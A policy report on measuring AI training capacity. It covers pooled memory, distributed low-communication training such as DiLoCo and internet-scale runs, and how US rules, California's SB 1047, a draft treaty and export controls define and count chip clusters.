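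In this experiment, the pool also didn't increase the size of the model that the GPUs could train. At 16 bytes per parameter, the state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 GB, which fits in the three H100s' 240 GB of HBM. The pool replaced the network as the link between the chips.

### What can live in a pool

Liaw and Chen tested storing training state in CXL memory. They further trained models of 7 and 12 billion parameters on one or two H100s, using CXL cards that belonged to a single server. When they spread the data over ordinary and CXL memory without regard to how it was used, training with one card ran at 72% to 94% of the speed with ordinary memory alone. The optimiser's update slowed the most, and with large amounts of data it took nearly four times as long from CXL memory as from ordinary memory.

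Liaw and Chen then kept the 32-bit parameters, the 32-bit gradients and Adam's averages in ordinary memory, and moved only the activations and the 16-bit copies to CXL. Speed rose to between 86% and 99% of the baseline with one card, and to at least 99% with two. The baseline was a system that already offloaded its training state, not one that kept everything in HBM. A pool behind a switch would probably do somewhat worse, since its latency is about three times that of a card in the server.

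Activations and 16-bit parameters are well suited to pooled memory because the GPU uses them in large blocks at predictable times, so software can fetch them in advance. The layer the GPU is working on must still be in HBM.

Optimiser state falls in between. Suppose 16 H100s in two servers train an 80-billion-parameter model at 40% utilisation, with four million tokens in each batch. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token, so a batch takes about five minutes. If each server can read from a pool at 23 GB/s, together they need 28 seconds to read 1,280 GB of training state and about 21 seconds to write back the updated numbers. That would slow training by about a sixth if none of the reading or writing overlapped with the calculation. This estimate includes only bandwidth, and Liaw and Chen's results suggest that latency would add to the delay. Even so, a pool could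 be usable for storing optimiser state if batches are large.

### Equal peak rates, different models

The table shows four sets of 16 chips, all with the same total peak rate of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The H200 matches the H100's peak rate but has more memory. The model sizes assume 16 bytes per parameter and leave out activations, and the times assume 40% utilisation. That utilisation is generous for the last two rows, particularly for the 16-terabyte pool, which is about 20 times the size of the one Xu and colleagues tested.

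| Chips and location of training state | Memory for state | Largest model | Time for 100 million tokens | Time for 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, HBM | 1.28 TB | 80 billion parameters | 2 hours | 2.4 years |
| 16 H200s, HBM | 2.26 TB | 141 billion | 4 hours | 4.2 years |
| 16 H100s, ordinary memory of two servers | 4 TB | 250 billion | 7 hours | 7.5 years |
| 16 H100s, CXL pool | 16 TB | 1 trillion | 26 hours | 30 years |

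The extra memory is of little use to so few chips for training from scratch, because computing speed limits them long before memory does. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens (about 15.6 trillion for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, estimated from its training compute), and 16 H100s would need more than two years to process one trillion with the smallest model in the table. Total FLOP/s is therefore a reasonable guide to who could create a large model.

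It is a much poorer guide to who could retrain an existing model. A hundred million tokens is a plausible amount for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, and all four sets could process that many in about a day or less. They differ in the size of the model they can hold. Yuan and colleagues designed MegaTrain for this kind of work, which they describe as light on computation but limited by memory.

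Memory also affects utilisation. Liaw and Chen found that larger batches raised training speed up to a point, and larger batches need more memory.

A rule that counted HBM as well as FLOP/s would distinguish the H200s from the H100s. But it would record 1.28 terabytes for all three sets of H100s in the table, because neither a server's ordinary memory nor a CXL pool is part of the accelerator package.

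## How much training capacity is lost when the hardware is far apart?

Distance can reduce training capacity because chips have to wait for data from other sites. Developers can avoid most of the waiting by exchanging data less often, but then each operation may improve the model less.

### The arithmetic of one update

The gradient of a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it takes 2.8 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second and 3.1 hours over a link of 100 megabits per second. In ordinary data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years this way over home connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

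Suppose each site has 1,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation and processes four million tokens per step. At six operations per parameter per token, a step takes 4.2 seconds. Sending 140 gigabytes every 4.2 seconds puts an average load of 264 gigabits per second on the link. If the sites exchange data only every 100 steps, the average falls to 2.6 gigabits per second, and if they do so every 500 steps, it falls to 0.5.

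A site needs a faster link than these averages suggest, because its chips stand idle during the exchange unless the software lets them keep training. With H steps between exchanges:

share of time computing = (H × step time) / (H × step time + exchange time)

The table applies this to the example. It counts one transfer of the full gradient, with no compression and no training during the exchange.

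| Link | Time for 140 GB | Exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 2.8 seconds | 60% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 1.9 minutes | 4% | 79% | 95% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 0.4% | 27% | 65% |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.1 hours | under 0.1% | 4% | 16% |

Compressing the data has the same effect as using a faster link. If a developer shrinks the data a hundredfold, the last row matches the 10-gigabit row. Signal travel time hardly matters, since 1,000 kilometres of fibre add only five milliseconds to an exchange that lasts seconds or minutes.

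### Training with fewer exchanges

In low-communication training, groups of accelerators exchange updates rarely, so slow links suffice. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the algorithm:

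1. Every group starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the data.
2. Each group m trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser and arrives at its own parameters, θₘ.
3. Each group calculates how far it has moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The M groups average their results: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. Every group starts the next round from the new θ.

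The simplest outer optimiser replaces θ with the average of the groups' parameters. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one.

This procedure is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. The groups' models diverge between exchanges, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them.

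DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but still sends each update all at once, so the link sits unused for most of a round and then becomes a bottleneck. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging each at a different step. The groups send 4-bit numbers and keep training while a fragment is in transit, then merge the result a few steps later. Epoch AI estimates that the combined techniques need about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

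These changes may not work separately. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a test that kept the overlap between training and communication but left out the fragments. Training broke down on a model with 1.5 billion parameters after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the settings the Streaming DiLoCo paper recommends.

### Groups that don't wait for one another

With both methods, one slow or broken group can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that removes this dependence. The groups, called learners, train continuously and report their progress to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment of the model is due for an update, the syncer collects it from the learners that have reported. It needs only one learner, but waits briefly for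 more if there is spare time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, applies the outer optimiser and sends the updated fragment back. A learner that has failed can copy the current model from another and rejoin.

The main benefit of dividing the hardware is resilience to failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, a chip fails about every 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism did useful work 58% of the time, even with software that lets training continue on the remaining chips. With the chips divided among eight learners, the figure was 88%. For a very large set of chips, dividing the hardware could therefore increase the training compute it delivers, but the evidence is indirect because the physical experiments used only about a thousand chips.

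Douillard, Rush and colleagues also added hardware temporarily during a run. They started with four learners and brought in 12 more for part of the run, enough to supply extra computation for half of the work. Training took 62% of the original time, compared with 80% when they did the same with ordinary data parallelism, and the finished models scored about the same. In another test, they combined two generations of Google's TPUs in one run. The amount and type of hardware training a model can therefore change during the run.

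### How much quality do separate groups lose?

Charles and colleagues provide the most systematic measurements. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight groups that exchanged updates every 30 steps. They searched for the best settings, such as the learning rate, for each combination and for ordinary data parallelism. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Percentages are relative to ordinary data parallelism.

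| Parameters | Ordinary training | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.508 (+0.7%) | 3.554 (+2.0%) | 3.621 (+3.9%) |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.657 (+0.2%) | 2.673 (+0.7%) | 2.698 (+1.7%) |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 (−0.1%) | 2.332 (+0.3%) | 2.351 (+1.1%) |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 (−0.2%) | 2.096 (+0.3%) | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of groups and shrinks as models get larger. With two groups it disappears at 2.4 billion parameters.

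These small percentage differences in loss represent larger differences in compute, because loss falls slowly as training compute rises. In the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.095, where N is the number of parameters. They trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with N². On this trend, ordinary training with about a fifth less compute would reach a loss 1% higher. By this rough conversion, eight groups training the 2.4-billion-parameter model did as well as ordinary training with 80% of the compute, and four groups training the 10-billion-parameter model did as well as ordinary training with 94%.

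This comparison still slightly favours separated hardware, because the owner of a single site could also use the outer optimiser, and a single group that used it beat ordinary training at every size. Measured against that single group, the two figures fall to 74% and 90%. Epoch AI estimates from the same study that going from one group to eight is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.5, which leaves 67%.

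Waiting longer between exchanges also makes the trained model somewhat worse. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that loss rose with the interval, though less for larger models. They also simulated the bandwidth that a 405-billion-parameter model would need for its chips to spend 95% of their time computing. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second, DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges needed 34, and DiLoCo with 300 steps needed 13. The required bandwidth falls by much less than the number of exchanges because these groups stop training during each exchange.

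Besides loss, models can be compared on how well they perform practical tasks after fine-tuning. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have rarely done this for models trained with DiLoCo. Their DiLoCo model did worse than one from ordinary training, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues attribute to a weaker implementation. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with 5 billion parameters, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Before fine-tuning, their DiLoCo models matched ordinary training on average at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. These results are encouraging for DiLoCo, but the models are small by current standards.

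### Training runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1 was an early attempt to train a model of useful size across continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, using hardware from 30 independent providers. Up to 14 servers on three continents worked at the same time, each with eight H100s. The servers used DiLoCo and exchanged 8-bit numbers every 100 steps.

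The chips spent 83% to 96% of the time computing. Their utilisation was 36% to 41%, close to the 38% to 43% that *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives for Meta's Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s in a single cluster. But Meta had to coordinate over a hundred times as many chips, so the similar figures don't rule out a loss from distance.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. In March 2026, the paper called it the largest run of its kind in both compute and model size. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could take part without approval. A validator program tested whether each participant's update improved the model and selected up to 20 updates per round. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round.

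In each round, the participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged compressed updates. The software divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This shrank each block by a factor of 146, from 131,072 bits (32 per number) to 896. Each participant stored the rest and added it to later updates, so the unsent information was delayed rather than lost. An exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

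Lidin and colleagues report limiting each participant's downloads to 500 megabits per second, which doesn't quite fit these figures. At that speed, downloading 19 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each would take ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limit was 500 megabytes (4 gigabits) per second. That is far faster than an ordinary home connection, but a hundredth of the speed of the 400-gigabit links common in data centers.

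The B200s were computing 94.5% of the time, but their utilisation was only about a quarter, near the bottom of the usual range. The batch size and the length of a round imply that each B200 performed about 5.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is about half the peak rate of an H100, and a B200's peak rate is more than twice an H100's. Distance may not be the reason for the low utilisation.

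On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, while Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in training data and methods. Developers have learned to choose better data since Llama 2 came out in 2023, and this improvement could hide a loss caused by separating the hardware. The run shows that distributed training at this scale works, but not how much compute a single site would have needed for the same result.

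Developers can also spread out reinforcement learning, which often follows initial training. In this phase, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes such a run for a 32-billion-parameter model on a global network that anyone could join. This phase suits slow links because the computers that generate answers receive new parameters from time to time and send back text, without exchanging gradients. They can also use a slightly outdated model, so they can keep generating answers while other computers update it. According to Epoch AI, the computers generating answers in the INTELLECT-2 run used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

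For initial training, public runs over the internet still use far less compute than frontier runs. Covenant-72B used about an eightieth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up about five and a half years after the end of 2025.

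But Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last that long, mainly because such projects would struggle to gather enough chips. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at that rate for 100 days would deliver about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training compute of the previous generation of frontier models. Epoch AI considers bandwidth a lesser obstacle, but notes that nobody has yet tested all the methods for saving bandwidth together or at a large scale.

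### A few large campuses on fast fibre

Large developers, by contrast, can pay for dedicated fibre and need to connect only a few sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites lie along 4,800 kilometres of fibre, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. The run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP over 100 days, at 30% utilisation. The sites would exchange gradients after every step, so the run would not need DiLoCo.

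The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradient takes up 144 terabytes. Each training step processes 1.1 billion tokens and takes about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the sites to exchange gradients, so that training takes at most 5% longer even if the chips sit idle during the exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. With links of 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

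The weakest assumption is the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated the figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research on how large a batch can be before it becomes wasteful. DeepSeek-V3's batches had at most 63 million tokens. At that size, a step in the imagined run would take 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would add about 80% to the training time. The developer would then need much faster links, training that continues during the exchange, or a method such as DiLoCo.

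Oracle's planned Zettascale10 system is large but not widely spread. heise online's *Zettascale10* reports that the first version will connect 800,000 Nvidia GPUs in several campuses within a two-kilometre radius in Abilene, Texas, and that Oracle scheduled it for the second half of 2026. Light crosses that area in about 20 microseconds. Oracle's figure of 16 zettaflops (1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s) is the sum of the chips' peak rates with 4-bit numbers, so it does not account for the network.

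Developers have already trained models across several sites. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind blog post (Douillard, 2026), reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, one full exchange over such a link takes 38 to 96 seconds, so conventional training would spend most of its time waiting. Google says its method was more than 20 times faster. Only Gemini 2.5 was a frontier model, and its buildings were close together.

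Developers also have good reasons to keep building large single campuses. Among the drawbacks of using distant sites, Epoch AI lists extra points of failure, the need for permits in several states and the risk that future training methods will need more communication. It expects companies to connect distant sites mainly when they can't get enough power in one place. That limit has been rising. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

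### A capacity formula for separated hardware

The formula for training compute needs one more factor when the hardware is spread out:

training capacity = combined peak rate × utilisation × seconds × T

The efficiency factor for separation is E = T × L. T is the share of time that the chips spend computing instead of waiting for other sites, and utilisation is measured only over that time. L accounts for the loss in model quality. It is the compute that a single site would need to train an equally good model, divided by the compute that the separated groups used.

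| Case | T | L | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 campuses on dedicated fibre (Epoch AI's plan) | 0.95 or more | 1 | 0.95 or more |
| 4 groups, 10 billion parameters (Charles) | depends on the links | 0.90–0.94 | at most 0.94 |
| 8 groups, 2.4 billion parameters (Charles) | depends on the links | 0.74–0.80 | at most 0.80 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 0.83–0.96 | unknown | unknown |
| Covenant-72B | 0.945 | unknown | unknown |
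| 10,000 groups (Epoch AI's extrapolation) | depends on the links | 0.17 | at most 0.17 |

In the last row, Epoch AI assumes that every eightfold increase in the number of groups multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, so 10,000 groups need six times as much compute as a single site. It calls this a naive estimate, since the experiments behind it stop at eight groups. The true loss could be smaller, because the penalty shrank as models grew, or larger, because real runs over slow links also compress their updates. Rahman calculates a more detailed factor by multiplying separate losses for the interval between exchanges, the compression and the drift between groups, but his values for large runs are also extrapolations.

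In one place, 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 1.03 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. If they were split into eight groups, with Covenant-72B's T of 0.945 and Epoch AI's L of 0.67, they would perform 9.7 × 10^23 operations in the same time and produce a model about as good as one that a single site could train with 6.5 × 10^23. E is therefore 0.63, a smaller effect than the threefold difference between the bottom and top of the usual range of utilisation. A run threshold would count all 9.7 × 10^23 operations, because it applies to the operations performed, not the quality of the model.

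## How do rules based on place and network speed define a cluster?

Chips spread across separate sites can keep much of their training capacity, so the effect of a hardware threshold depends on which chips a regulator counts together. Between 2023 and 2025, US officials, California legislators and a group of researchers wrote four definitions of a cluster. These definitions use up to three tests: where the machines are (place), how fast the network between them is (link speed), and whether they work on the same job (joint use).

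### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) printed it in full. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to cover the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The secretary also had to write a technical definition and update it regularly. Until then, an interim definition applied, with three conditions:

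1. The machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
2. They are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
3. Together they have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A set of machines had to meet all three, so one that failed any of them fell outside the definition, however large it was.

Section 4.2, which contains the conditions, does not define "datacenter". The word could mean a single building or a campus with several buildings. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings, connected by fast fibre. If the campus is one datacenter, the company has one cluster of about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits and has to report it. If each building is a separate datacenter, the company has two clusters of about 0.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s each and does not have to report either.

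"Transitively" means that machines can belong to the same cluster without a direct link. If server A has a fast link to server B, and B has one to server C, all three are in the same cluster. Without this word, an operator could argue that no two servers in a data center were connected, because servers usually connect through switches rather than directly to one another.

The speed condition is less clear, because it could refer to each link or to all of a machine's links combined. A server with eight network cards of 50 gigabits per second has no link above 100, but its total is 400. "Over 100" also excludes a network that runs at exactly 100 gigabits per second, which is a standard Ethernet speed.

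The order used the same three conditions in a provision on cloud computing. The provision directed the secretary to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the secretary set other criteria, a model qualified if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the definition. For reports from US developers, exceeding 10^26 operations was enough. Read literally, the interim criteria for foreign customers left out a run of that size split between two data centers that each had a peak rate below 10^20 FLOP/s.

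President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before its definition had been tested for long in practice. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* describes the revocation as part of his first wave of executive orders.

### California drops the place test

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, borrowed most of the order's wording. It defined a cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second", with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, that "can be used for training artificial intelligence" (California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis). According to a July 2024 summary by the law firm Orrick, the bill placed duties on the operators of such clusters.

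The bill does not require the machines to share a data center, so two buildings could form one cluster if the network between them was fast enough and counted as "data center networking". The words "can be used" make the definition depend on what the machines are able to do. An operator who used a cluster only to answer users' questions would still have been covered if the machines could train a model.

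Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The Commerce Department raises the speed

In the same month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule under the executive order. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) defines a cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity".

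As in California, the machines no longer have to be in a single data center. The phrase "data center networking" may keep part of that requirement, because a long-distance fibre link between two campuses is arguably a different kind of network. But the bureau omits "data center" where it asks for comments on the new thresholds, and describes the machines as connected by "networking of over 300 Gbit/s". That wording would more clearly include links between sites, but it is not in the proposed regulation itself.

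Dropping the place test broadens the definition so that it can cover machines in several data centers, but the higher speed requirement excludes some networks that the order covered, such as those with links of 200 gigabits per second.

The bureau gave no reason for either change. It may have chosen 300 gigabits per second because it falls between two common network speeds, 200 and 400. No standard product would then be exactly at the threshold, as 100-gigabit Ethernet was under the order.

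The bureau sought the reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on industries important to national defence. It said it wanted to know how many US companies were developing powerful models or had the hardware to do so. It also wanted to judge whether the armed forces' suppliers could rely on those models, how well companies protected them against cyberattacks, and what dangerous abilities an adversary might exploit. These reasons support counting hardware that could train a model, wherever it is, but they don't imply a particular network speed.

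Companies would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if they planned any model or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all large technology companies. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

For clusters, the duty would have applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. These verbs fit a company that buys and installs hardware, but they fit less well when a company uses software to join two sets of machines it already owns. "Developing" might cover that, but the proposal doesn't define the word.

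AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked the order the rule was meant to carry out.

### How many chips reach 10^20?

All three US texts set the size of a cluster at 10^20 operations per second, but none specifies a number format. The table shows how many H100s it takes to reach that rate. The last row uses the rate Nvidia advertises for models in which half the parameters are zero, which is twice the ordinary rate.

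| Method of counting | Operations per second for one H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 9.9 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit numbers, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 |

The Commerce Department's proposal specifies "without sparsity," which excludes the last row of the table. A note in the proposal counts a multiply-accumulate step as two operations, as the rates in the table do. An operator who counted each step as one operation would need 202,000 H100s at 16 bits to reach the same figure.

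That still leaves a factor of two between 16-bit and 8-bit counts. The phrase "for AI training" could help exclude formats that no one trains with, but developers train with both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. The formats it covers will also change over time. Google's machine with 9,600 TPU 8t chips exceeds 10^20 operations per second only with 4-bit numbers, so its status under the US wording would depend on whether 4-bit arithmetic is good enough for training.

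### The draft treaty of 2025

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, wrote a draft treaty to bring almost all AI chips into monitored facilities, while the US officials wanted reports on the few largest clusters. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips or "networked cluster" with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The 10^20 threshold is about 6,300 times as high.

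Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
- The total bandwidth between separate servers is more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The biggest difference from the executive order is that the tests are joined by "or" instead of "and". Chips in one building count together even if nothing connects them, and so do chips on different continents that work on the same job. This risks counting hardware that can't train a model together, but requiring hardware to pass every test risks leaving out some that can.

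The treaty's examples include Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, "every supercomputer", and three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. Two such servers are within the limit because they have exactly 16 H100s. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s exceeds it, since a B200 has more than twice the peak rate of an H100.

Unlike the condition in the US texts, the treaty's bandwidth condition adds up the links between servers, so the total grows with the number of servers even if every link is slow. About 417 homes, each uploading at 60 megabits per second, would reach 25 gigabits per second. The treaty doesn't specify whether to add up each server's connections or the bandwidth between each pair of servers, which could give very different totals for a large group.

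Two other phrases could cause disputes. The definition begins with "any set of AI chips", which could cover chips that are neither in one place nor connected. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because the accompanying notes on If Anyone Builds It describe clusters as "sets of interconnected chips". The treaty also calculates capacity by adding up each chip's TPP, which gives a peak rate, but calls the result "effective" computing capacity, which sounds like an allowance for utilisation.

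### Why sixteen?

The drafters give several reasons for the limit of 16. It has to fit the treaty's run thresholds of 10^22 FLOP (approval) and 10^24 FLOP (ban). They calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

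With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, both runs take 2.5 times as long. Either way, 16 undeclared chips are enough for a run that needs approval but impractical for a banned one. The drafters accept this because they consider training on such a small scale a minimal risk, as long as the treaty also bans research into better training methods.

Cost is another reason, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Few hobbyists would therefore cross the limit, and nobody would do so by accident with a few old game consoles.

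A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. The drafters think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They acknowledge that a limit of 16 is well within the difficult range, but say it may have to fall to eight. A footnote to the treaty says that 16 is twice the limit that the companion book calls clearly safe.

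Another option considered was to introduce the limit in stages. States would have ten days to declare and centralise data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, and so on. This would give intelligence services time to improve their methods for finding small sites, but it would also give states more time to hide chips.

### Evidence for place, link speed and joint use

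The four definitions require different evidence because they combine the tests in different ways.

| Text | Status | Place | Link speed | Joint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | One data center, required | Over 100 gigabits per second, required | No test |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed in September 2024 | No test | Over 100 gigabits per second, required | No test |
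| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Not final by November 2024; underlying order since revoked | No explicit test | Over 300 gigabits per second, required | No test |
| Draft treaty (2025) | Proposal by researchers | Enough on its own | Over 25 gigabits per second in total, enough on its own | Enough on its own |

A rule based on place is the easiest to check. An inspector needs a site plan, a list of the chips with their serial numbers, and a rule on where the site ends. According to If Anyone Builds It, intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a cluster at the executive order's threshold would be hard to hide on any of the counts in the table of H100s. For much smaller sites, the drafters suggest sales records, compulsory reports and interviews with technicians who build data centers. Chips are also slow to move, so an inspection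 remains valid for some time, but it can't show whether the chips in a building work together.

To check link speed, an inspector needs a map of the network that shows the speed of every network card, switch port and cable. For connections that leave the site, the inspector also needs the fibre contracts and details of the equipment at both ends. The legal text should specify whether the rated speed or the current setting counts, because an operator can set a port below its rated speed and later use software to increase the setting. Even the rated speed can change if the owner upgrades the network.

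Under a "transitively connected" rule, it is easier to prove that machines belong to the same cluster than that they don't. At eight H100s per server, a cluster of 101,000 chips has about 12,600 servers. An inspector can show that they all belong to one cluster by finding a chain of about 12,600 fast connections, without testing all 79 million possible pairs. To show that two groups are separate, however, the inspector has to rule out every fast path between them, including paths that software could open.

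A chain of fast links is also a poor measure of how well the machines can train together. Suppose a single link of 400 gigabits per second joins two halls with 50,000 chips each. Under the Commerce Department's wording, they form one cluster if the link counts as data center networking. Yet each chip's share of the link is only 8 megabits per second, compared with about 350 gigabits per second on Google's Virgo network. The halls might still train a model together if they exchanged data infrequently, but the speed test treats them the same as a hall in which every chip has a fast connection to every other.

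Joint use is the criterion closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it is also the hardest to prove. The evidence is in the operator's records of which chips the scheduling software assigned to a job, what data passed between sites, and which saved versions of a model each site loaded. An inspector would need these records from every participating site and company for the whole period in question. Network traffic alone may not be enough, since a site that sends a few gigabytes every 20 minutes could be training a model or making a backup.

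The treaty's term "workloads" isn't limited to training, so two data centers that run the same chatbot could form a covered cluster. "Networked to perform workloads together" could also mean either that the chips have done so or that someone set them up to do so. An inspector needs logs to show that the chips have worked together, but a network's design documents and contracts may be enough to show that it was set up for that purpose.

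In principle, chips could provide evidence of how an operator uses them. If Anyone Builds It cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that secure mechanisms for this would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible within months. The drafters knew of no significant progress by 2025, so they chose to centralise the chips where inspectors can visit them.

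## How do export rules count chips by buyer, installation or customer?

Export officials have to decide whether a seller can send chips abroad before anyone has installed them, while definitions of a cluster start from machines that are already running. At that point the seller can usually name the buyer and the destination, but may not know how the buyer will network the chips. In 2025 and 2026, US officials tried counting chips by the country or company that receives them, by the installation that houses them, and by the customer who uses them, perhaps from another country.

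### Caps on countries and companies

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, required a licence to export advanced chips to anyone in any country. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), one exception let exporters ship chips without a licence to 18 allies and partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. For many other countries, officials would normally approve licences until exports to that country reached a cap, and they would normally refuse licences for the most sensitive countries.

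The rule also set limits for companies. Under an exception for small orders, any one recipient could get up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies that wanted more could apply for one of two approved statuses. "National" status covered specified locations up to a specified size. "Universal" status, for companies from the United States and certain allied countries, covered data centers in most of the world. A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country.

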